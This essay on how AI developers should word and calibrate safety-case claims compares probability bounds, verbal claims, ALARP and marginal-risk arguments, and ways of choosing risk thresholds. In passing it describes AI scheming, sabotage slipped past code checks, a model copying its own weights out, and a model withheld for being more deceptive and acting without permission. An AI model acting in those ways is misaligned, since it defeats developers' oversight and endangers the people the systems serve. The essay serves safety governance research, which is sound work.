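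The text offers guidelines for future safety cases and makes no top-level claim about a particular model. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, such as containment and monitoring, as well as approval by senior leaders and incident investigation. thezvi lists their headings in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and none of them is a bound on the probability of harm. thezvi thinks that following all the guidelines would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

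Some of the guidelines do call for thresholds. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. This is much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. The newspaper also reports that the guidelines cover only training, so they would give no guidance on how to word a claim about deployment.

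When OpenAI does describe a standard for deployment, it uses the word "sufficient". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a system with High capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to such harm. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still describes the test as whether the combined protections "are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Like "unacceptable", "sufficient" implies a limit but doesn't specify it.

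A company can make expensive decisions without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without the user's permission. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have been good for users, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a model that users loved but that had a small chance of causing a disaster.

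In November OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

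None of these claims contains a number, but a single confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the third. A bound on risk can still hold after one bad event. So a claim without a number can be easier to refute than a quantified one if it concerns something an assessor can check. But all four claims are about how models behave or what developers can detect, not harm, so they would make better sub-claims than top-level claims.

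### What a number would have fixed in Google DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a good test of the plain-statement approach because outside reviewers examined it in detail. Its top-level claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, with no probability or grade attached. The argument is that an AI would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness (an adequate understanding of what it is and its circumstances) to cause such harm, and that the model lacks at least one of them.

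*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had only limited contact with Google DeepMind. They thought the safety case's argument was unusually explicit for the field, which made its faults easier to find.

One fault was that the case did not define "severe harm". Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society, rather than the company, should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society reaches a consensus, the company has to say what scale of harm its case covers. Adding a probability would not have helped, because "a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm" still leaves severe harm undefined. The definition the reviewers supplied includes figures, such as losses above $1 billion, but these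 measure the size of the harm rather than its likelihood.

One of the reviewers' two examples of severe harm without stealth doesn't meet their own definition, which shows how easy it is to lose track of a definition even after writing one. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. That is less than half the financial loss the definition requires. The other example, the CrowdStrike outage, does qualify, because it caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

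The reviewers couldn't tell what system the claim covered either. "The model" might have meant Gemini alone or Gemini with tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The setting was "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. Google DeepMind could have added a number without fixing these omissions, but anyone who seriously tried to estimate it would have had to ask which system and which employees it covered, since the answers would change it enormously.

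The claim was also broader than its evidence, which a number in the top-level claim could not have strengthened. Google DeepMind apparently meant to cover only harm from misalignment, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the case included honest mistakes or a person misusing a scheming model. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of top humans on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. Another premise, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, rested on a short paragraph about companies' record of preventing sabotage by their staff.

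The case did not justify any period of validity. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, any models developed before the next regular round of testing would stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers pointed out that developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities being tested, because situational awareness makes a product more useful. They wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A number would have made the missing justification more obvious, but Google DeepMind would still have had to justify the period it chose.

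The lack of a number was a bigger problem for the treatment of remaining doubts. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters for its own argument but concluded that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable, and complained that it neither quantified the risk nor explained why it was acceptable. If the risk threshold had been 1 in 10,000, a doubt that might add 1 in 1,000 would clearly have been too large to leave unresolved. Without figures, a list of doubts can include both serious and trivial ones without distinguishing them.

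The reviewers were reluctant to use numbers for their own judgements. They considered publishing likelihood ratios for the test results, which compare the probability of a result if a claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. They used five verbal categories instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because the inputs to the ratios would be "highly subjective" and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also judged in words how much rigour the case needed, based on the severity of the harm, exposure to it and how controllable it would be, as car makers do.

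This is good support for Balesni and colleagues, since experts in safety assurance looked closely at the evidence and declined to put numbers on it. It also makes the reviewers' complaint about unquantified risk a little awkward, because they were asking Google DeepMind for a figure that they themselves would probably have struggled to derive from the same tests. Arguably, Google DeepMind, which had far more information, should at least have explained which doubts it thought were large and why it could accept them.

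### Being precise without a probability

Defenders of verbal claims can reply that most of these faults came from careless wording. This invented claim avoids them: "Until 31 March, Gemini 2.5 Pro, running as a coding agent for one named team with the listed tools and monitoring, will not cause losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths through scheming." It specifies the system, setting, period and outcome, and it is clear what would make it false. It is much more useful than "The probability of severe harm from our AI is less than 1 in 10,000."

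Anthropic's reports already have some of this precision. The August report covers named models as of 15 July 2026 and describes eight specific pathways to harm from misalignment. The 2025 pilot stated the conditions under which its conclusion would extend to future models. A developer can specify these things without estimating a probability, and probably should do so before trying to estimate one.

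The invented claim uses the phrase "will not", but nobody can be certain of that, so the developer has to express the uncertainty somewhere. It could say that the risk is "very low", but readers will again disagree about how low that is. Or it could keep the plain statement and report its confidence separately, as Bloomfield and Rushby allow. If it expresses that confidence as a percentage, the miscalibration objection applies to the percentage instead.

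A compromise is to attach a range to each grade. "Very low" might mean a risk below 1 in 10,000 over the claim window, and "low" a risk between that and 1 in 1,000. A developer that can't defend a precise figure might still be able to defend a range, and teams could add up the upper limits to check whether their combined risk was acceptable. Ranges would also let a reviewer say how large an error was, but they would not prevent large errors. The developer with the spotless ten-year record would still be claiming "very low" when the true risk was above the range for "low".

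## The case for comparing or reducing risk instead of bounding it

A developer that doesn't want to defend a figure for the total risk can instead argue about changes in the risk. It can claim to have reduced the risk as far as is reasonable, as required by the British rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Or it can claim that its system has a low marginal risk, meaning the system adds little to the risk that would exist without it. Both claims are useful, but a limit on the total risk is still needed.

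### As low as reasonably practicable

Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for dealing with extreme harms. Safety engineers usually assess a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, and any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10 billion chance would look equally bad. An assessor who reasoned this way could never approve a model that had any chance of causing such a catastrophe, or even prefer a safer model.

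Under ALARP, the developer weighs the cost of each further safeguard against its benefit, and must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research have argued that a training method can cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk.

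An ALARP top-level claim for RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, might read: "Over the next three months, the risk that the coding agent causes unacceptable harm is as low as reasonably practicable. RobotCorp has adopted every known safeguard except those whose cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk."

Feakins and colleagues don't use this kind of wording in their example of a safety argument. Their top-level goal is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", which, read literally, means that no catastrophe will happen. ALARP can't support that claim because it allows some risk to remain.

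The ALARP claim has an advantage over a bound alone, because a reviewer can refute it by finding one easy safeguard that the developer skipped. It also gives developers a reason to keep reducing risk once they are below the threshold. And when a fix is easy enough, developers can see that it is worth making without a calibrated probability, as with the file permissions that Anthropic's team found while preparing its pilot risk report.

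Expensive safeguards are harder to judge. Suppose unacceptable harm has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each quarter and would cost RobotCorp $50 million on average. A safeguard that halves the risk for $20,000 a quarter prevents $250,000 of expected losses, so RobotCorp must adopt it. The next safeguard would halve the risk again, preventing another $125,000, but it costs $2 million. If the risk owner considers a cost of sixteen times the benefit grossly disproportionate, RobotCorp can stop there. Its ALARP claim is then true at a risk of 1 in 200, which is fifty times the bound in its original claim.

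British regulators prevent this by setting an upper limit, usually an annual chance of death. Above the limit, a risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, however much it would cost to reduce. A British-style claim for RobotCorp would therefore be that the risk is both below 1 in 10,000 and as low as reasonably practicable. The second condition is a valuable addition to the threshold but can't replace it.

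ALARP doesn't solve the problem of infinite severity either. If a catastrophe is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, so no finite cost could be disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. Giving the harm a very large but finite value would fix both this and the original multiplication of probability by severity. Setting a minimum size for the harm is not enough, because the category can still include human extinction. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts any incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe. A bound on probability avoids the multiplication, although whoever chooses the bound still has to consider how bad the outcome would be.

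Feakins and colleagues could reply that ALARP was never meant to be a mechanical calculation. They call for a rigorous assessment of each context, and they think regulators, users and developers should all help decide how much residual risk to tolerate. This is a sensible way to handle harms that nobody can price, but the result depends heavily on who is judging. Without industry standards to show which safeguards are normal, a developer also has a lot of freedom to decide what is "reasonably practicable".

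Google already weighs safeguards against their costs, but without ALARP's bias towards safety. ALARP would require a developer to adopt a safeguard whose costs slightly exceed its benefits, whereas a developer that simply balances the two can reject it. Google's framework calls for mitigations proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, Google thinks the strongest security levels are probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders can adapt. For models that could fully automate its AI research teams, it recommends much stronger security despite that harm.

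### Adding little to the existing risk

The marginal risk of a deployment is the difference between two probabilities:

P(outcome | system deployed) − P(outcome | system not deployed)

If the chance of a major cyberattack this year is 5% without a new model and 5.1% with it, the model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. A developer could bound this difference or describe it in words.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose a qualitative safety case for running a model inside the company. It would compare the model with the AI systems and other tools that the public can already use, and argue that the added risk is not "meaningfully greater". Public models already create some risk, so the developer can concentrate on how internal use differs. For example, the internal model might be more capable, have access to more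 sensitive systems or lack the usual safety filters.

A comparative top-level claim would read: "Over the next three months, our internal use of this model will not pose a meaningfully greater risk of catastrophe than publicly available AI systems and other tools." "Meaningfully" leaves as much room for disagreement as "unacceptable" does.

Google applies similar reasoning to the misuse of its models. When it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for an external release, it may consider what other companies' public models can do and how well protected they are. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk.

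The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that comparing a model's risk with that of models already available helps keep precautions proportionate. Withholding a model achieves little if criminals can download an equally good one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them.

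Marginal risk can also be easier to study than total risk. Researchers can give one group of volunteers the new model and another group only existing tools, then compare how well they do on a relevant task. This provides evidence about the difference the model makes, though it doesn't reveal the probability of a catastrophe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most current evaluations don't systematically make such comparisons. It also warns that a comparison on release day can miss later harm, because users can retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards.

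Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It abandoned that approach in February 2026 because the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

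### Ten small increases

Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a quarter, and a developer releases a model that increases it by 10%. The developer argues that the marginal risk is small, and its board agrees. The same thing happens with the next nine releases, each of which increases the new total by another 10%. Even if all ten claims are true, the total risk after the tenth release is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, which is about 1 in 3,900 a quarter.

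If society had set a limit of 1 in 5,000, the eighth release would have exceeded it. The marginal claim for that release would not have shown this, because the increase was 10%, the same as for each of the seven releases before it. After fifty releases, the risk would be more than 1 in 100.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in risk. It calls this approach a slippery slope, especially for open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but can't recall downloaded weights. The *International AI Safety Report* compares small increases that accumulate to the frog in slowly heating water.

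Competition can make the problem worse. If ten companies offer equally capable models, and any one of them would be enough for a terrorist, withdrawing a single model would make no difference. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, yet the risk would disappear if all ten withdrew their models. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks are unavoidable only for a company acting alone.

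In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) reviewed twelve companies' policies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They worry that this could let the companies' standards weaken together. Every company also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit would at least make any weakening visible.

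A developer can stop the baseline from moving by fixing it at a particular date. OpenAI assesses whether a model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example would show an increase of about 160%, which would be hard to call marginal. But the developer would then again need a threshold for how large an increase is too large.

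Google uses both kinds of baseline. It defines its critical capability levels for misuse relative to a world without generative AI, so improvements in competitors' models don't affect whether a model meets the definition. But when deciding whether to release a model that has reached one of those levels, Google may consider competitors' models in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that baseline moves as those models improve.

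Defenders of marginal claims can also reply that total risk may not grow, because society can adapt. The *International AI Safety Report* suggests that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example, if defences reduced the total risk by 10% after each release, it would be about 10% lower after ten releases than at the start. This is possible, but someone has to measure the total risk to know whether it is happening.

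Anthropic promises to do something like this. Its Risk Reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and it has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own contribution is limited. When an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that these reports will cover both overall and marginal risk. This should make a gradual increase in overall risk easier to notice, but the policy doesn't set a numerical total at which Anthropic would have to stop.

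Delaney and colleagues recognise that many small changes can make an internal system much riskier than the version a company assessed, so they recommend quarterly reports as a backstop. These would help most if each report compared the current system with the version originally assessed as well as with the latest public models, which will usually have improved in the meantime.

### When there is nothing to compare with

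A control safety case often concerns outcomes for which public models provide no useful baseline. Suppose a developer wants to show that its unreleased model won't copy its own weights to an outside server. A public chatbot with no access to the company's network has practically no chance of copying those weights. If the internal model's chance is 1 in 1,000, its marginal risk is also about 1 in 1,000, and the developer still has to decide whether that is acceptable, just as it would without the comparison.

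Delaney and colleagues explain that internal models differ from public ones because they often have privileged access to training infrastructure, security controls and model weights, and receive little outside scrutiny. The comparison works better for another danger they discuss, malicious employees. An employee who wants help with a cyberattack could use a public model instead, so it makes sense to ask how much more the internal one would help.

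The companies' policies mostly follow this division. Google leaves other public models off its list of factors for judging safeguards against misalignment, although it may compare the security of its weights with that of similar models. OpenAI defines its risk tiers for loss of control by what a model can do, such as reliably evading detection, without comparing the model to existing tools.

A developer could instead compare a new model with, for example, its previous internal model or a human employee who has the same permissions. Comparing each model with its predecessor would let risk rise gradually, as in the ten-release example. The human comparison is more promising because companies already accept some risk that staff will steal from them. But it would require evidence that safeguards designed for people work equally well on an AI. Barrett and colleagues withdrew that assumption from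 RobotCorp's safety case.

The developer could also compare the consequences of an escape instead of its probability. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, one more copy on a criminal's server may add little danger. This argument is reasonable for a developer well behind the frontier but much weaker for the leading companies. Delaney and colleagues point out that these companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before the public gets anything comparable.

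## How the risk threshold is chosen

Barrett and colleagues don't say where RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 on the total risk comes from. They list this among the open defeaters to their safety case and rate it as moderately serious. They plan to use the scheming allocation, which is a quarter of that limit, to work out how many planted faults RobotCorp's code checks must catch, so an arbitrary limit would make this target arbitrary too.

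Clymer and colleagues offer their figure of 0.1%, ten times RobotCorp's, only as an example. A developer that wants a firmer basis for its threshold can borrow a limit from another industry, scale the limit to the size of the harm, weigh the harm against the benefits, take a share of a total risk limit for society, or start from the risk level its evidence can support. For RobotCorp, these methods can give thresholds that differ by a factor of about 300.

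### Borrowing a number from another industry

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews the risk limits used in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and shipping. Some regulators had looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities like driving, but most seem to have copied other regulators.

AI developers could copy them too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the American aviation limit and the British nuclear limits as examples of the explicit criteria that frontier AI lacks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an American limit on the frequency of large core meltdowns in nuclear reactors. Converted to annual figures, they look like this:

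| Event | Limit as written | Annual equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that prevents safe flight and landing (US) | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1 in 330,000 for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year |
| Large core meltdown (US) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
| Death of a member of the public from a nuclear plant (UK): "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 per person |
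| The same death: "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in a million per plant-year | 1 in a million per person |
| Unacceptable harm from a coding agent (RobotCorp) | 1 in 10,000 over three months | 1 in 2,500 per company |

The risk limits measure different things, so expressing them all in years doesn't make them directly comparable. This applies even though RobotCorp's limit seems to allow four times the risk of a core meltdown.

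The British figures limit the risk to each individual, so a threshold for accidents based on them becomes looser as more people are exposed. Suppose 500 people work alongside RobotCorp's robots, and the company decides that the agent's code should not expose any of them to a yearly risk of death above 1 in a million. If an accident would kill one of the 500 at random, the yearly chance of an accident can be as high as 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. That is 1 in 8,000 a quarter, close to the figure RobotCorp chose. With 5,000 people alongside the robots, the same method would permit a 1 in 800 chance of a death each quarter.

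A limit on each person's risk of death does not work for catastrophes. An AI system with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would satisfy it, although the expected death toll would be about 8,000 people a year.

Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and they agree much less on these than on limits for individual deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set the limit for an individual's risk of death at 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable annual probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. A developer could therefore justify very different thresholds by choosing which precedent to cite.

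A limit per reactor suits a country with a modest number of reactors, because a hundred reactors exactly at the limit would produce about one core meltdown a century. But a software company can supply the same coding agent to 10,000 customers. If the risk to each customer were exactly at RobotCorp's threshold, an average of one customer would suffer unacceptable harm every quarter. Because all the customers would use the same model, a single flaw could also affect many of them at once.

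The aviation limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour has a similar problem. An aircraft makes one flight at a time, but a company can run a thousand copies of an agent in parallel, so one hour could contain a thousand hours of use. Aviation experts also had experience to draw on when they chose their limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that AI used for jobs such as emergency response and urgent medical triage has no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate, and that there is no agreement on what the rate should be.

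Borrowing a risk threshold from nuclear power or aviation also leaves out the design rules that accompany it there. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, safety in those industries starts with designs that can withstand specified accidents, and probability estimates are then added to cover a wider range of failures. The design step is hard to reproduce for an AI model because the model doesn't consist of components that engineers can evaluate separately.

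HSE, the British safety regulator, never intended its nuclear limits to apply unchanged to every industry. A later edition of its document on tolerable risk, available from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explained that hazards differ between industries and that people accept some more readily than others. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which companies now use widely, then extended the general framework, though not necessarily the same figures, beyond nuclear power. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises both such targets and the way they are used.

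British risk limits come in pairs, and an AI developer could easily confuse the two. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen, treats risks above the upper limit as intolerable and applies ALARP to those below it. Once a risk is below the lower limit as well, a company can usually satisfy ALARP by following up-to-date codes and good practice. The familiar 1 in 10,000 is an upper limit, so a risk just below it is barely tolerable, and a developer would be wrong to cite that figure to show that a risk is acceptable.

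It may be better to copy the reasoning behind a risk threshold than the number itself. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the commission's advisers approached the problem in 1980 by comparing nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Pollution from a coal-fired plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The advisers proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, and a goal of fewer than two.

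RobotCorp could compare its agent with human programmers in the same way. Suppose industry records suggested that human-written code led to unacceptable harm about once per 1,000 company-quarters. If RobotCorp required the agent to be ten times safer, its threshold would be 1 in 10,000, and that number would have a derivation, which it now lacks.

The NRC eventually set goals that use a different comparison. Under the first, an average person living near a reactor should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the reactor's limit is 1 in 2 million. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. These comparisons are easy to explain to the public, but they are again about the risk to an individual.

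### Scaling the limit to the size of the harm

Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, an approach they take from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization uses a risk matrix with five levels of probability, from "extremely improbable" to "frequent", and five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The more severe the outcome, the less probable it must be for the risk to be acceptable. For AI, Clymer and colleagues suggest that the severity scale might range from 10–100 deaths to humanity losing all control over its future.

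Without a rule like this, thresholds can end up the wrong way round. RobotCorp accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million, which is an expected loss of $1,000. A developer that applied the example figure of 0.1% to a catastrophe costing $1 billion would accept an expected loss of $1 million. The outcome is 100 times worse and the permitted probability is ten times higher, so the expected loss is 1,000 times as large. To keep it at $1,000, the developer would need a threshold of 1 in a million. (These sums use the smallest loss that would count, so the real expected losses would be higher.)

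Many people would want the threshold to fall faster than that, because a society can recover from a hundred small accidents more easily than from one huge one. The NRC's advisers proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths then counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000. If the same exponent is applied to money, a loss 100 times larger counts as about 250 times worse, and the threshold for the $1 billion catastrophe drops to about 1 in 2.5 million.

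RobotCorp's single threshold doesn't distinguish between unacceptable harms of different severity. RobotCorp counts any death and any loss above $10 million as unacceptable harm, so it treats an accident that kills one person the same as one that kills 500. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators avoid this problem by plotting a line on a graph that shows the highest acceptable frequency for each number of deaths. A safety case could approximate the line with two or three claims. For example, RobotCorp might claim a risk below 1 in 10,000 for losses above $10 million and below 1 in a million for losses above $1 billion.

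Scaling derives one threshold from another, so the first must be set some other way. It also requires some idea of how bad each outcome would be. Lee and colleagues observe that people discussing AI safety often have to infer the severity of harms that nobody has yet seen, which makes acceptable thresholds hard to define.

### Weighing the harm against the benefits

In an earlier example, a coding agent saved a company $2 million a quarter but might cause harm costing $50 million on average. The company breaks even if the chance of harm is 2 in 50, or 1 in 25, which is 400 times RobotCorp's threshold of 1 in 10,000. If the company used RobotCorp's threshold instead, it would be requiring $400 of benefit for every dollar of expected harm.

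Such a high ratio might be reasonable, because the company gets the savings while someone else may lose a hand. Break-even calculations ignore who gains and who suffers. Regulators can correct for this when they set thresholds. For instance, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

Barrett and colleagues have not done a cost-benefit analysis for RobotCorp. They acknowledge that even a decision to keep funding the project should weigh the expected productivity gain against the cost of building the safeguards and gathering the evidence, and against the disruption from false alarms. They count the lack of this analysis as a sign that their case isn't yet coherent.

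Few regulators have done such an analysis systematically either, though shipping is an exception. Koessler and colleagues explain that maritime regulators took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, which had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships. They used company revenue to estimate the benefits. If airlines earned $1 billion for every death, for example, a ferry route that earned $10 million a year would be allowed one death a century.

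Koessler and colleagues doubt that revenue would work for AI, because it may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A threshold based on revenue could also allow far too much risk. At the same invented ratio, an AI company with revenue of $50 billion would be allowed 50 deaths a year, and more as its revenue grew.

They nevertheless think that cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because AI may offer benefits that no other industry can match. Anyone who attempts it has to decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how strict to make the threshold. A threshold that is too strict will block some systems that would have done more good than harm, while one that is too lenient will let through some dangerous ones. If the harm would be irreversible, it makes sense to set a stricter threshold, even if that blocks more beneficial systems.

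### Sharing out a total

Society cares about the combined risk from all AI systems, so the threshold for one system could be derived from a limit on that total. Suppose a government decides that the chance of an AI catastrophe should be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. Ten developers sharing that risk equally would each be allowed 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 40,000 a quarter if spread evenly over the year. A developer that divides its share equally among four separate systems would have to keep the risk from each at or below 1 in 160,000 a quarter.

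This method would prevent the gradual increase in total risk that claims about marginal risk allow, because a new system would have to fit within the existing total. But if ten more companies entered the market, each of the original ten would have to give up half its share. Equal shares would also be odd if one company had 90% of the customers, while shares based on size would reward the company that had grown fastest.

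American rules for rocket launches are a small example of this arithmetic. They used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. To simplify licensing, the regulator replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same in total. An operator whose rocket posed little danger from toxic gas could then accept slightly more risk from debris. A single company can easily make this trade, but rival AI developers would need someone to manage the total and settle disputes about it.

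*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers having a single project build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This would avoid most of these disputes because the project's board could set the thresholds for every model. The board would still have to decide how much total risk to accept, but it could set thresholds by type of risk, with a lower tolerance for an irreversible loss of control than for AI concentrating power in a few hands.

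### Starting from what a developer can show

A developer could instead set the threshold at the lowest risk its evidence can support. If its tests can support a bound of 1 in 1,000 but nothing lower, it claims 1 in 1,000. It can then fully defend its claim, which RobotCorp cannot currently do.

The objection is that setting the threshold from the safety evidence is circular, because the threshold is used to judge whether that evidence is good enough. A developer with worse tests would get an easier target, and no developer could ever fail. Koessler and colleagues want companies to set thresholds in advance because a company that already has its risk estimate has a strong incentive to find it acceptable.

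The threshold should still take into account what people can demonstrate, as the NRC's advisers did in their proposed goals. They doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that the chance of a large fuel melt was much below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, because of complications such as sabotage and earthquakes. They therefore kept 1 in 10,000 as the goal for a melt and gave the public a second layer of protection by proposing a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radiation. If that second chance were 1 in 100, the combined risk of a large release would be 1 in a million per reactor-year, and nobody would have to demonstrate such a small number directly.

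RobotCorp could do something similar with its code checks and the physical limits on its robots. Suppose it could show that at most 1 in 200 sabotage attempts would get past the checks, and that at most 1 in 200 of those would also get past the physical limits. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 40,000, which equals the scheming allocation. This only works if the second rate holds for sabotage clever enough to get past the checks.

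If a developer can't meet the threshold by any route, the consistent response is not to deploy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends strictly following the rule that developers must demonstrate safety, but acknowledges that it may be impossible to produce watertight safety cases for very advanced models before training them.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a less drastic way to cope with poor evidence. They recommend that developers choose a risk threshold, map the ways a model could cause harm, and estimate how capable it would have to be to exceed the threshold without further safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would then depend mainly on that level of capability, which is easier to test than risk. Until risk estimates become more reliable, the risk threshold would inform decisions but not determine them. A number like 1 in 10,000 would be used mainly to set the capability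 level, and might not appear in the top-level claim.

Even a threshold set in advance can bias the estimate that a developer compares with it. A team that knows it needs a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 has a strong incentive to arrive at an estimate just below that, such as 1 in 12,000. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors to estimate each step towards the harm. An assessor who sees only one step will find it harder to push the overall estimate below the threshold.

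### Who should decide

Each of these methods depends on a value judgement, such as how much a life is worth or how cautious to be about irreversible harms. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make such judgements. When they published, they knew of only tangential academic work on risk thresholds for AI. They encouraged companies to start experimenting while regulators explored the subject.

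*Bounding the Black Box* argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can settle the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and calls for structured public deliberation to set it. Standards bodies would then turn the agreed rates into enforceable technical standards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, also object to companies alone deciding what is "safe enough". They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether developers meet them, and they point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products.

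Newman and colleagues mention a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures for reducing the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. Some added that thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties identified them. The survey supports having thresholds, but it doesn't show what probability of catastrophe the experts would tolerate.

Public deliberation would be slow and might not end in agreement. Koessler and colleagues concede that these judgements are hard for one person and harder for a whole society. They reply that companies already make them implicitly every time they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start early.

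The case for outside involvement also depends on who would be harmed. If RobotCorp risked only $10 million of its own money, its board could reasonably choose any threshold it liked. The board has much less right to decide what probability of a robot killing a customer's employee is acceptable, and a frontier developer has even less right to decide this for a catastrophe that would harm people who have never used its products.

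### Harm in numbers, probability in words

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds, with input from trusted actors, at which severe risks would be intolerable. The commitment let them define the thresholds by estimates of risk or by other factors, such as what a model can do, and they have mostly chosen capabilities.

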